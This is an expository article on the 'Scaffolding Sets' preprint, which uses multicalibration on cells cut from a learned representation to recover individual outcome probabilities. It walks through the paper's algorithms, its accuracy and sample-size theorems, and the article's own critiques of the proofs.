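# The "Scaffolding Sets" method for predicting individual probabilities

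## Individual probabilities and the question the paper asks

A predictor is a function that gives each individual a score between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a tumour spreading. A predictor can be right about large groups but badly wrong about the people in them. Scaffolding sets are a small collection of groups proposed to address this problem. If a predictor's scores match the observed frequencies in every one of these groups, they must also be close, on average, to individuals' true probabilities.

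Maya Burhanpurkar, Zhun Deng and Cynthia Dwork of Harvard University and Linjun Zhang of Rutgers introduced the method in *Scaffolding Sets*, a November 2021 preprint that appears to have no conference version. The preprint grew out of the theory of algorithmic fairness, which Dwork, a computer scientist known for work on privacy in data analysis, had helped to found a decade earlier. *Scaffolding Sets* asks whether one can find a small collection of groups such that matching frequencies on those groups guarantees accurate individual probabilities. It offers a proof of concept, a construction that provably works under assumptions nobody can check on real data.

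### One person, one outcome

Suppose an algorithm gives a patient a 0.3 probability of dying within five years. After five years, the record shows only whether the patient died. Nobody can repeat those years many times to check whether the patient dies about 30% of the time. In the lecture abstract *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, Dwork (2022) called the meaning of probability for such non-repeatable events "the defining problem of AI", because without an answer it is hard to specify what an ideal prediction algorithm should do.

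*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an answer that works when records contain little information: sort patients into a few types, for instance by age and the shape of the tumour's boundary, and read a patient's score as the fraction of that type who have the outcome. This fails once the record includes a whole genome, because every patient is then the only one of their type and the fraction can only be 0 or 1.

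Burhanpurkar and colleagues rely on the statistician Philip Dawid for the philosophy. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) discusses the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The figure seems to come from a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. That is a frequency in a group, but Jolie belonged to many groups, and the frequency among women with the mutation and her medical history would differ from the frequency among women with the mutation and her diet. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Matching on more details does not obviously solve it, because the group shrinks until only one person is left.

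Dawid also tries the opposite route. He considers a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every evening, using any method. The only requirement is that, in the long run, the average forecast agrees with the frequency of rain on every subset of days identifiable from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid had proved in 1982 that any two forecasters who use the same information and meet this requirement must agree in the limit. Group frequencies can therefore determine individual probabilities if the checks cover enough groups.

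The result has serious gaps. Changing the forecasts for any finite number of days would not make them fail a check, and no general method guarantees forecasts that pass. The forecasts also depend on the information used to make them, and Dawid flatly denies that "objective" individual risks underlie them. Still, the theorem is a useful introduction to the scaffolding problem, which amounts to asking how few groups would be enough to get the same result.

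Burhanpurkar and colleagues get around the philosophy with a definition. Write X for an individual's recorded features, a list of d numbers, and Y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The true probability function is

p*(x) = E[Y | X = x],

the expected outcome for an individual with features x. "True" here means true relative to the record. Suppose that 30 percent of patients of a certain age and sex die within five years, and that a scan would split them into equal halves with death rates of 10 and 50 percent. Without the scan, p* is 0.3 for all of them. With it, p* is 0.1 or 0.5, and 0.3 survives only as an average.

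If the records are so detailed that no two people share one, p*(x) applies to a single person, which raises the old question of whether it can be anything other than 0 or 1. Burhanpurkar and colleagues assume that some function p* generates the outcomes, but leave open whether its values are fractions or only zeros and ones.

### Calibration on one group and on many

Since nobody observes p*, practical checks on a predictor compare its scores with outcomes. The standard check is calibration. A predictor p̂ is α-calibrated if, for every score v,

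|E[Y − p̂(X) | p̂(X) = v]| ≤ α.

With α = 0, calibration means that exactly 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan turned calibration into a fairness criterion by requiring it within each of several demographic groups, so that a score means the same thing regardless of a person's group.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, went much further. Their notion, multicalibration, covers a whole collection of sets S₁, …, S_K, which may be very numerous and may overlap in any way. In the form that Burhanpurkar and colleagues use, it requires

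|E[Y − p̂(X) | p̂(X) = v, X ∈ S_k]| ≤ α, for every score v and every set S_k.

(The original definition is slightly weaker and exempts a small fraction of each set.)

Calibration alone does not guarantee accuracy. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always predicts a 50 percent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Multicalibration can fail in the same way when the collection contains the wrong sets. For example, if the members of four equally large groups, A, B, C and D, have true probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 respectively, a score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the whole population, because the average true probability is 0.5. The score is also calibrated on A and C together and on B and D together, because the average in each pair is 0.5. But it is off by 0.3 for every person, so its error against p*, the average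 squared difference between score and true probability, is 0.3² = 0.09.

Adding more sets of this kind to the collection would not help, but adding the set made up of A and B would expose the problem, because only 20 percent of its members have the outcome.

### Finding a bad slice and correcting it

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exploits failures of exactly this sort. It starts by giving everyone the score 1/2 and then repeats a simple loop:

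1. Pick a set S from the collection and a narrow band of scores around some value v. The members of S whose current scores fall in that band form a slice. Skip the slice if it is too small to measure reliably.
2. Estimate from the data what fraction of the slice has the outcome, and compare this with the slice's average score.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in the slice, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
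4. Stop when no slice of any set fails the comparison.

In the example, if the collection holds only the whole population, A with C, and B with D, the algorithm makes no changes and leaves every score at 0.5. If the collection also includes A with B, the algorithm finds the gap of 0.3 and lowers the scores in that set to 0.2, which halves the error to 0.045. The only people in the population who still score 0.5 are then those in C and D, and 80 percent of them have the outcome. The algorithm raises their scores to 0.8, which reduces the error to zero.

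Each correction brings the predictor closer to p*, even though the algorithm never sees p*. Suppose a slice has n members, and that their true probabilities exceed their scores by δ on average. Write p for a member's true probability and s for the current score. Adding δ to every score lowers the total squared error by

Σ(p − s)² − Σ(p − s − δ)² = 2δ·Σ(p − s) − nδ² = 2nδ² − nδ² = nδ².

Some members may end up further from their own probability than before, but the total squared error falls. The algorithm needs only δ, an average over many people, which can be estimated well from the observed outcomes in the slice. Using an estimate instead of the exact δ makes the gain a little smaller, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that it stays bounded away from zero. Since the total squared error starts at no more than the size of the population and cannot fall below zero, the loop must end. The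 bound on the number of corrections depends on the tolerance, the width of the score bands and the size of the smallest set, but not on how complicated p* is or how many sets the collection contains.

The argument shows that the predictor moves toward p*, but not that it reaches p*, because the loop ends once no set in the collection reveals a gap. Burhanpurkar and colleagues point out that reaching p* is not even the expected result, since the sets may be unrelated to what drives the outcome.

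The obvious response is to use a very rich collection, which is also desirable for fairness. If the collection contains every set that a modest computation can recognise from the data, it protects groups that nobody thought to name, including groups whose members have come to accept their mistreatment as justified and would never ask for protection. But rich collections are enormous. With 30 yes-or-no features, fixing the values of four already gives 438,480 possible sets. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is manageable, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of sets because the algorithm may have to go through the whole collection to find one bad slice.

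Whether a faster search exists depends on a problem called weak agnostic learning. A learner receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in a given class has at least a modest correlation with the labels, the learner must return a rule, perhaps from outside the class, that has at least some smaller correlation with them. The problem is called "agnostic" because no rule in the class is guaranteed to fit the labels well, and "weak" because the learner needs to achieve only that smaller correlation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues label individuals so that any set on which calibration fails correlates with the labels, which lets a fast learner find a useful correction quickly. They also prove the converse, that any fast method for multicalibration yields a fast weak agnostic learner for the same class. Researchers regard agnostic learning as very hard in general. Under standard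 cryptographic assumptions, the time for multicalibration must in the worst case grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of sets.

Calibrating a predictor on a richer collection of sets gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation. A perfectly accurate predictor is calibrated on every set. Burhanpurkar and colleagues asked whether calibration on a few well-chosen sets could ensure accuracy, and therefore calibration on every other set, without too much computation.

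### From similar treatment to true probabilities

Dwork had come to this question through fairness. Her lecture slides from June 2022, *The Calculus of Inclusion*, begin with the failings of fairness criteria for groups. One such criterion requires an advertiser to reach equal shares of two groups, but a steakhouse could satisfy it while showing its advertisements to the vegetarians in one of them.

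Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed a criterion for individuals: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. Formally, let M(x) be the probabilities with which a classifier assigns each possible decision to person x, let D measure the difference between two such lists of probabilities, and let d(x, y) measure how dissimilar two people are. Fairness then requires

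D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

For example, the approval chances of two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 0.1. Dwork and her coauthors called access to the distance measure d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, thought that choosing d could require sociologists, lawyers and specialists in the relevant field. They proposed asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs instead, but this cannot guarantee the original criterion for all pairs.

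The true probabilities would fill this gap, at least where the chance of the outcome is what should count. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that p* defines a natural distance between two people, the difference in their true probabilities. They present multicalibration as a compromise for when p* cannot be obtained, stronger than fairness to a few large groups but weaker than a correct score for each person.

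*Outcome Indistinguishability*, which Dwork wrote with three authors of the multicalibration paper and Gal Yona, gives up on p* as a target altogether. Its criterion concerns what an observer could detect. Imagine a medical board that receives patient files with five-year outcomes. The outcomes are either the real ones or simulated ones, which come from tossing for each patient a coin weighted by the predictor's score. For a chosen class of tests and a tolerance ε, the predictor passes if

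|Pr[test accepts a real file] − Pr[test accepts a simulated file]| ≤ ε

for every test in the class. The authors define four versions, in which the board sees only the files, or also each patient's score, or may query the predictor about any patient it likes, or may read the program's code. When the board sees the scores, the criterion is essentially multicalibration, with the tests playing the part of the sets.

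A predictor can pass and still be far from the truth. In the four-group example, a board that can only distinguish A and C from B and D will find positive outcomes in half the files on each side, whether the outcomes are drawn from p* or from the constant score 0.5. Dwork and colleagues give a more extreme case. Suppose the true probability is 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest, and no efficient computation can tell from the files who belongs to which half. The score 1/2 then passes every efficient test, although its error against p* is 0.25, which is as bad as ignoring the files. They call trying to recover the true laws from observation "futile" in this sense, since no efficient analyst could refute the simple random model.

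The scaffolding problem reinstates the target. Given m independent examples of features and outcomes, a method must output a collection of sets whose number grows no faster than a polynomial in m, such that *every* predictor p̂ that is multicalibrated on the collection satisfies

E[(p̂(X) − p*(X))²] → 0 as m → ∞.

This has to hold for every such predictor, even the worst one, so the accuracy must come from the sets. The limit on their number rules out the trivial solution of taking all sets, and Dwork called the desired kind of collection "small but mighty". In the four-group example, two sets are enough: the whole population, and A together with B, which is a level set of p* because everyone in it has the same true probability.

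The drastic case shows that no efficient method can succeed for every p*. Burhanpurkar and colleagues therefore assume, roughly, that p* varies smoothly with a short list of numbers computed from the features. Outcome data cannot confirm that the resulting sets are the right ones, because that would require comparing the scores with p* itself. Dwork acknowledges this in her slides: "Impossible to know whether or not we have succeeded!"

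## How the sets are built and why calibration on them gives accuracy

The construction starts from the observation that if a collection contains every level set of p*, any predictor that is multicalibrated on the collection must be close to p*. In the four-group example, the level sets are A and B together, where everyone's true probability is 0.2, and C and D together, where it is 0.8. Suppose the collection contains both level sets, and a predictor scores everyone in A at 0.1 and everyone in B at 0.3. The predictor is not calibrated on the first set, because 20 percent of the people who score 0.1 have the outcome. Its average score over the set is 0.2, which matches the frequency of the outcome there, but calibration requires a match among people who have the same score. A predictor is exactly calibrated on this set only if it scores everyone in it at 0.2.

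In the general case, suppose a predictor gives the score v to some members of the level set where p* equals u. Everyone in the set has true probability u, so the expected outcome among those members is also u, whichever members they are. If the predictor is calibrated to within α on this set, then |u − v| ≤ α. The same holds for every level set and every score, so every score is within α of the true probability, and the squared error against p* is at most α².

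Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had come close to this in 2017. They sorted people into bands of width λ by an arbitrary predictor's scores and showed that if a new predictor is calibrated on those bands, its error against p* is at most 4α + λ larger than the old predictor's. If the old predictor is p*, its error is zero, so the new one's is at most 4α + λ. They used the result to show that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly.

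The method needs few sets, however complicated p* is. Rounding true probabilities to multiples of 0.01, for instance, gives at most 101 level sets. The sets are hard to find, because sorting people by true probability requires knowing that probability.

The proof also works for pieces of level sets, as long as the pieces together cover the population. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, describe the sufficient condition as containing the level sets of p* or refinements of them. The sets can also be approximate. If p* varies by at most t within a set, then among people in the set who share a score, each person's true probability is within t of the average, so each score is within α + t of the truth. It is therefore enough to divide the population into small groups whose members have nearly equal true probabilities, without knowing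 what those probabilities are or which groups have the same one.

### Cutting up a representation

To find such groups, Burhanpurkar and colleagues use a representation ĥ, which turns an individual's d features into a shorter list of r numbers. The paper assumes that p* varies smoothly with these numbers, so people with similar numbers have similar true probabilities. A common belief about neural networks is that the early layers extract a useful description of the input and the last layers turn it into a probability. The method takes ĥ as given (the next section explains where it comes from) and discards the layers that follow it.

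Algorithm 1 of the paper cuts the space of these r numbers into cells:

1. Start with one box large enough to hold everyone's representation.
2. Cut the box into B bands along the first number, placing the cuts at quantiles so that each band holds an equal share of the people.
3. Cut every resulting piece into B bands along the next number, and continue until all r numbers have had their turn.
4. Define each set as the people whose representations fall in one of the final pieces.

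This gives K = B^r disjoint cells, and each person belongs to exactly one. Cells far apart may have the same true probability, for example if a risk is high at both very low and very high body weight, but the algorithm does not have to merge them. It does not use the outcomes when it makes the cuts.

The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the quantiles in step 3 come from the people in the piece or from the whole sample. The calibration proof assumes equal numbers in every cell, which requires quantiles within each piece. The accuracy proof derives a cell's width from the distribution of each number separately, which fits quantiles over the whole sample better. If the r numbers are independent, the two readings give nearly the same cells.

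Algorithm 2 turns the cells into a predictor. It splits the data at random into two parts, which the analysis takes to be halves of n people each. It builds the cells from one half and uses the other to produce a predictor that is multicalibrated on them. Any multicalibration method will do for this, including the iterative one from 2017, but disjoint cells allow a much simpler choice. The score for everyone in a cell is the share of positive outcomes among the people from the second half who fall in it:

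p̂(x) = (positive outcomes in x's cell) / (people in x's cell).

The scores don't need repeated correction, because correcting the score in one cell cannot affect the calibration of another. Splitting the data ensures that the outcomes used to compute the averages did not influence how the cells were built, so they are a fair sample of the outcomes in each cell.

*Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) uses the term "regressogram" for a predictor of this form, which assigns each cell of a partition its average outcome. Burhanpurkar and colleagues go further by applying it to a learned representation and proving an accuracy guarantee for every predictor multicalibrated on the same cells.

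### How finely to cut

A larger B makes the cells narrower, so the people in each cell are more alike, but each cell also has fewer people, which makes its share of positive outcomes harder to estimate. Suppose each half of the data contains 10,000 people and r = 2. With B = 5 there are 25 cells of about 400 people each, and if the true share of positive outcomes in a cell is one half, the observed share will typically miss it by √(0.25/400) = 0.025. With B = 20 there are 400 cells of about 25 people each, and the typical error is 0.1.

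Suppose people's two numbers are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and p* equals the first number. Each band has width 1/B, so giving everyone in a cell the cell's exact average as their score still leaves an average squared error of 1/(12B²). Estimating that average from a sample adds the rest of the error.

| B | Cells | People per cell | Typical miss at a true share of one half | Squared error from cell width | Squared error from sampling | Total error against p* |
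|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.0033 | 0.0004 | 0.0038 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 400 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0067 | 0.0069 |

Ten bands work best here. Because Algorithm 1 does not use the outcomes, it cuts the second number as finely as the first, even though p* does not depend on it. The extra cuts only make the cells smaller, so each unnecessary number in a representation does some harm.

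### Calibration needs almost no assumptions

Theorem 3 of the paper concerns calibration alone. It assumes only that the people in the data are independent draws from one population, and that n is at least a constant times K log(K/δ), where δ is a small allowed probability of failure. The cell averages then satisfy

|E[Y − p̂(X) | p̂(X), X ∈ S_k]| ≤ C·√(K log(K/δ)/n) for every cell S_k,

where C is a fixed constant. Each cell contains about n/K people, so √(K/n) is the familiar sampling error of an average over that many people. The logarithm is the price of asking all K averages to be good at once.

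The proof first shows that cutting at quantiles gives every cell between 1/(2K) and 2/K of the population. It follows that, with high probability, each cell contains at least n/(4K) people from the second half. A standard inequality then bounds the gap between the observed and true shares in each cell, and adding up the failure probabilities extends the bound to all cells at once. The predictor gives everyone in a cell the same score, so there are no smaller groups with equal scores to check.

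The theorem is meant for large samples. Its guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 2K·exp(−n/200K), which is below zero for 25 cells and 10,000 people, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that size. With 100,000 people, the last term is about one in ten million. The constants are probably far from tight, since 10,000 people in 25 cells is an average of 400 per cell, and averages over 400 people are quite reliable in practice.

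Theorem 3 does not require ĥ to be good. If ĥ sorted people by a number unrelated to the outcome, the cells would be as uninformative as pairing A with C and B with D in the four-group example. Good calibration on the cells is therefore no evidence that the scores are accurate for individuals.

### What accuracy requires

The extra condition is Assumption 6, which says that ĥ is close to a representation h from which p* can be computed smoothly. There must be a function w with p*(x) = w(h(x)) such that, for any two points a and b in the representation space,

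|w(a) − w(b)| ≤ L·‖a − b‖^β, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

This is called Hölder smoothness. The simplest case is β = 1, or Lipschitz smoothness, where the true probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. Smaller values of β allow sharper changes over short distances. The error of the representation, e_h, is the average squared distance between ĥ(X) and h(X). The assumption also requires each of the r numbers to have a probability density that is bounded and positive over its range. Otherwise, a band containing an equal share of the people might span a wide gap and group people who are not alike.

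Under Assumption 6, Theorem 7 states that *every* predictor that is α-multicalibrated on the cells satisfies, up to a constant factor,

E[(p̂(X) − p*(X))²] ≲ L²·r^β/B^{2β} + L²·e_h^β + α²,

provided that n is at least a constant times B log(rB). The expectation averages over both individuals and data sets.

The term L²·r^β/B^{2β} comes from the width of the cells. Each cell is about 1/B wide along each of the r numbers, so two of its members are at most about √r/B apart. Smoothness then limits the difference between their true probabilities to about L(√r/B)^β, and squaring this bound gives the term.

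The term L²·e_h^β comes from error in the representation ĥ. The algorithm groups people by ĥ, but their true probabilities depend on h, so some people share a cell with others whose true probabilities are rather different. Collecting more outcomes or using finer cells does not reduce this error if ĥ stays the same.

The remaining term, α², is the calibration error, as in the argument for perfect level sets. The proof adapts that argument to approximate level sets. It compares a person's score with the average true probability of people in the same cell with the same score, then compares that average with the person's own true probability. Calibration controls the first gap, and the smoothness of w and the quality of ĥ control the second.

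Burhanpurkar and colleagues note that if p* is always within ε of a smooth function of h, rather than exactly equal to one, the bound grows by ε². But on real data nobody can measure e_h or ε, since both depend on the unknown p*. Theorem 7 solves the scaffolding problem only if the representation error goes to zero as the data grow, a condition called the Learnability Assumption.

### The price in data

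For the cell averages, Corollary 9 replaces the calibration term with the sampling error and gives a bound of order

L²·(r^β/B^{2β} + e_h^β) + B^r/n,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising B shrinks the width term but increases B^r/n. With Lipschitz smoothness and L and r held fixed, the two are of the same size when 1/B² = B^r/n, that is, when B = n^{1/(r+2)}. For 10,000 people and r = 2 this gives B = 10, the best row of the table, although the rule ignores constants and should not be expected to find the best choice exactly. In general, with B chosen in this way, the error is of order

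L²·e_h^β + L^{2r/(r+2β)}·n^{−2β/(r+2β)}.

The exponent of n determines how quickly the error falls as n grows. Under Lipschitz smoothness, and leaving the representation error aside, halving the squared error takes 2^{(r+2)/2} times as much data, which is about 2.8 times for r = 1, 8 times for r = 4 and 64 times for r = 10. Partitioning the space of 30 raw features without a representation would take about 65,000 times as much. Rougher functions also need more data. With r = 4 and β = 1/2, halving the error takes 32 times as much.

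No method can improve on this rate across the whole class of problems. By a known lower bound from statistics, every estimation method has an error of at least a constant times L^{2r/(r+2β)}·n^{−2β/(r+2β)} on some p* of the assumed form. This worst-case optimum is called the minimax rate, and the cell averages attain it, up to logarithmic factors, only if the representation improves quickly enough. In the Lipschitz case with fixed L, e_h has to fall at least as fast as n^{−2/(r+2)}, again up to logarithms, or the representation error will dominate. The optimal B also depends on L and β, which a user would not normally know.

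### If the representation is poor

Nobody can confirm Assumption 6, so it matters what happens when it fails. Suppose ĥ came from a complete predictor p̂₀ = ŵ(ĥ(x)), such as a neural network, where ŵ is its final layers. When setting up the problem, Burhanpurkar and colleagues say their procedure will "never" harm the accuracy of such a predictor, but the formal result, Proposition 12, is weaker. It shows that replacing the predictor's scores with the cell averages raises the error against p* by at most a term that shrinks as the cells become narrower and the number of people in each grows.

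A smooth ŵ gives nearly the same score to everyone in a small cell. Among all constant scores for a cell, the average true probability has the smallest squared error. So if a network scores everyone in a cell at about 0.6 and their average true probability is 0.5, changing the scores to 0.5 reduces the squared error, whatever the individual probabilities are. The added term accounts for the small differences between the network's scores within a cell and for the noise in estimating the average.

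The proposition does not require p* to be related to ĥ, but it does require ŵ to be smooth and ĥ to have a continuous, positive density over its whole box. Limiting the size of the network's weights during training can encourage smoothness. The proposition covers only the cell averages, not every predictor multicalibrated on the cells. Its proof seems to omit a cross term, so the added error may shrink more slowly than the paper's formula indicates.

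Replacing a network's scores with averages can increase its error. In the example behind the table, a network that computed p* perfectly would have an error of zero, and replacing its scores with averages over 100 cells would raise the error to about 0.0025. The proposition is most reassuring when the network is well short of perfect and there are enough data to keep the added term small.

### Adding named groups

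A user may also want calibration on particular demographic groups, whether or not the cells are good. Burhanpurkar and colleagues propose multicalibrating on 𝒢 ∪ 𝒮, where 𝒢 is the collection of these groups and 𝒮 is the collection of cells. A predictor that is multicalibrated on 𝒢 ∪ 𝒮 is also multicalibrated on 𝒮, so Theorem 7 still applies if the representation is good. If it is not, the predictor is still calibrated on every group in 𝒢.

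The groups may overlap with the cells and with one another, so simple cell averages no longer suffice, and the user has to return to the iterative algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Its running time is manageable for, say, 100 cells and ten groups, but small groups are more of a problem because they increase the amount of data needed. In the 2017 bound, the data requirement grows as the inverse of the smallest set's share of the population, raised to the power 3/2, so a smallest set one quarter the size requires eight times the data.

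Adding the groups can help even when the construction succeeds, because Theorem 7 bounds only the average error over the whole population. An average squared error of 0.0025 could mean that everyone's score is off by 0.05, or that the scores are perfect for 99 percent of people and off by 0.5 for the other 1 percent. Calibration on the groups rules out the second case if that 1 percent is a group in 𝒢 and its scores are all too high or all too low.

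## Where the representation comes from and what the experiments show

The accuracy guarantee of Theorem 7 is limited by the quality of the representation ĥ. Burhanpurkar and colleagues call it folk wisdom that a network's early layers contain a useful representation. If this is right, anyone can get a candidate ĥ by training an ordinary network on the outcomes and discarding its last layers.

Decent evidence supports a loose version of this idea. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes how networks trained on images tend to learn similar first-layer features, such as edge-like patterns and blobs of colour, whatever the task, while their last-layer features are specific to the task. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the layers of three language models and finds that some intermediate layer beats the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. But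 the method also requires that p* vary smoothly with the layer's numbers and that the layer have few of them.

The theorems about finding ĥ do not, in fact, concern the layers of trained networks. They obtain ĥ from linear regression.

### A straight line fitted to a ramp

Theorem 15 assumes that p* is itself a neural network, of the form

p*(x) = W_k σ(W_{k−1} σ(… σ(W₁x))), with σ(u) = max(0, u).

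Each W is a table of weights, and σ, known as the ReLU function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes a single number, W₁x, which is a weighted sum of the features. No layer adds a constant, or "bias". To find ĥ, the method fits the outcomes with ordinary least squares:

Ŵ₁ = the weights W that minimise (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − WXᵢ)², and ĥ(x) = Ŵ₁x.

If the features have a symmetric distribution, so that x and −x are equally likely, and meet some milder conditions, the representation error e_h is of order d/n.

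The formula seems to cover a great variety of deep networks, but it describes only one shape. Write u for W₁x. If u is negative, σ turns it into zero, and every later layer also outputs zero because none of them adds a constant. If u is positive, doubling it doubles the output of every layer. So if q(1) is the network's output at u = 1,

p*(x) = q(1)·max(0, u).

This is a ramp function, zero on one side and rising linearly on the other, regardless of how many layers the network has. Since the features are symmetric, half the population has a true probability of exactly zero.

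A linear fit can also recover the right direction because of the ramp's shape. The function max(0, u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and |u| is the same at x and −x, so under a symmetric distribution |u| has no correlation with any feature. The fit therefore converges to the u/2 term, h(x) = ½q(1)·W₁x, which has half the slope of the ramp.

With r = 1, the cells are bands along this line, and Corollary 16 bounds the error against p* by a constant times d/n + (log n)²/n^{2/3} + α². The cells are useful when the shape of p* is unknown. Someone who knew that p* was the ramp 2·max(0, h(x)) could instead double ĥ, replace negative values with zero and get an error of order d/n, which shrinks faster for a fixed number of features.

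Real features are rarely symmetric. Burhanpurkar and colleagues suggest centring them, or adding −x to the data for every x, which for images means adding photographic negatives. But centring does not make a lopsided distribution symmetric, and the paper does not specify what outcomes the added points should have. If each −x had the same outcome as x, the pair would contribute Yx − Yx = 0 to the correlation between features and outcomes, and the fit could not find a direction.

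### Other shapes, and symmetric ones

Theorem 20 is more useful, because it allows biases and other activation functions. It assumes that p*(x) = g(W₁x), where g can be almost any one-variable function with bounded slope. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The theorem also requires that the features be Gaussian with mean zero and that the average slope γ = E[g′(W₁X)] not be zero. The same least-squares fit gives ĥ, and e_h is again of order d/n.

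The proof rests on Stein's identity, which for Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ gives

E[p*(X)X] = Σ·E[∇p*(X)] = γ·ΣW₁ᵀ.

Least squares estimates Σ⁻¹E[YX], which equals γW₁ᵀ, so the fitted weights point in the right direction whatever the shape of g. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace this estimator to 1982.

The condition on γ excludes every symmetric g. If g(u) = g(−u), the slope at u cancels the slope at −u, so the average slope is zero. Suppose u is a person's body weight relative to the average, and the risk of dying is equally high for very thin and very heavy people. The fitted weights are then pure noise, but Algorithm 1 still uses them to divide people into quantile bands. If there are many features, a random direction is almost unrelated to body weight, so each band contains thin, average and heavy people in roughly the usual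 proportions. Everyone then gets a score close to the average risk.

Other estimators can handle some of these cases. Bruna and Hsu describe one that averages the matrix Y(XXᵀ − I) over the data, with features scaled to unit variance, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average. It works for g(u) = u² with an amount of data proportional to d, but both it and the straight line fail for u³ − 3u. Researchers classify such functions by their "information exponent", roughly the lowest degree of polynomial that correlates with them. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) lists an exponent of 1 for the ramp and 2 for |u| and u². Some methods lower the exponent by transforming the outcomes before the fit. This cannot help with yes-or-no outcomes, because any transformation of 0 and 1 only shifts and rescales them.

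Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), single-index models divide largely by whether the function is symmetric. A learner can begin to recover the direction of a non-symmetric function with no minimum number of examples per feature, but for a symmetric function that number must pass a critical value.

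### Several directions from several tasks

A single weighted sum will often not be enough to determine p*. To find r of them, Burhanpurkar and colleagues use transfer learning, which draws on data from related tasks. For example, T hospitals might record the same d features, with the risk in each depending on the same r weighted sums.

1. Fit a separate least-squares line to each hospital's data, which gives T lists of d weights.
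2. Put the lists side by side in a table with d rows and T columns.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the table, and keep the first r. These define ĥ.

By Stein's identity, each hospital's fitted weights are close to W₁ᵀm_t, where W₁ now has r rows and m_t lists the average slopes of that hospital's risk along the r weighted sums. One hospital gives one direction, and hospitals with different slopes give the others. Theorem 24 covers hospitals that share the same p* but have different patients, and Theorem 26 covers hospitals whose patients are alike but whose relation between features and outcomes differs. In both cases, e_h is of order r(d + T)/(nT). With d = 100, r = 4 and 100 hospitals of 1,000 patients each, that is 0.008, ignoring constants, compared with d/n = 0.1 for one direction from one hospital.

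Both theorems assume Gaussian features and tasks diverse enough for their slopes to span all r dimensions. The features have mean zero in every task, so in Theorem 24 the variances and correlations of patients' features can differ between hospitals, but the means cannot. If the risk is the same at x and −x in every hospital, all the slopes are zero and adding more hospitals does not help.

Similar results already existed. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) recovers a shared set of directions when the tasks are linear, and *Sample Efficient Subspace-based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (2021) does so for non-linear tasks with normally distributed features. Burhanpurkar and colleagues use this kind of result in a new way, to obtain the cells.

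### Can the method beat the network it came from?

Burhanpurkar and colleagues construct two examples in which networks of a given kind cannot approximate p* but the method can. They use these examples to answer an objection they raise, that a network able to supply sets that determine p* might also be able to learn p* directly, which would make the sets unnecessary.

Theorem 28 concerns bias-free ReLU networks whose weights all lie between −C and C. The true probability function p* matches such a network in every layer except the last, where its weights are larger, so its output is about twice what any network within the limits can produce. If p* is around 0.6, those networks cannot output much above 0.3. The cell averages have no such limit and are near 0.6.

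Loosening the limits on the last layer would remove the gap in the example. The example also makes little use of the cells. The proof uses a population in which p* stays within about 5% of a single value, so predicting the overall frequency of the outcome for everyone would be off by at most about 0.03 in the example, while the networks are off by nearly 0.3. Making that single prediction is equivalent to using the method with B = 1, where one cell contains everybody. According to Corollary 29, Theorem 15 can supply ĥ, but Theorem 15 requires half the population to have a true probability of zero, which contradicts the proof's choice of population.

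Theorem 30 relies on a more serious limitation of networks. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) constructs a function that a three-layer network of moderate width can express, but that no two-layer network can approximate beyond a certain accuracy unless its width grows exponentially with d. This holds however large the weights are. The function depends approximately only on the length of the input vector. A three-layer network can square each feature, add up the squares and apply a function of one number to the total. A two-layer network can only add up functions of separate weighted sums, and it needs an enormous number of them to approximate a function of length.

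Burhanpurkar and colleagues rescale this function to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as p*. If ĥ is close to the total computed inside the three-layer network, roughly the squared length, then dividing ĥ into bands and averaging the outcomes within each band gives a good approximation to p*, so the averaging in effect replaces the missing layer. The theorem assumes such an ĥ is available, and the statement of this assumption still contains the drafting note "will modify later".

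Remark 32 extends the limitation on two-layer networks to Gaussian features and concludes that Theorem 20 can provide the ĥ. Comparing the two theorems suggests that it cannot. Theorem 20 covers functions of one weighted sum of the features, but the length of the feature vector depends on all d features, and with standard Gaussian features any one weighted sum accounts for only about 1/d of the squared length. The least-squares fit would not find a useful direction anyway, because a function of length is the same at x and −x.

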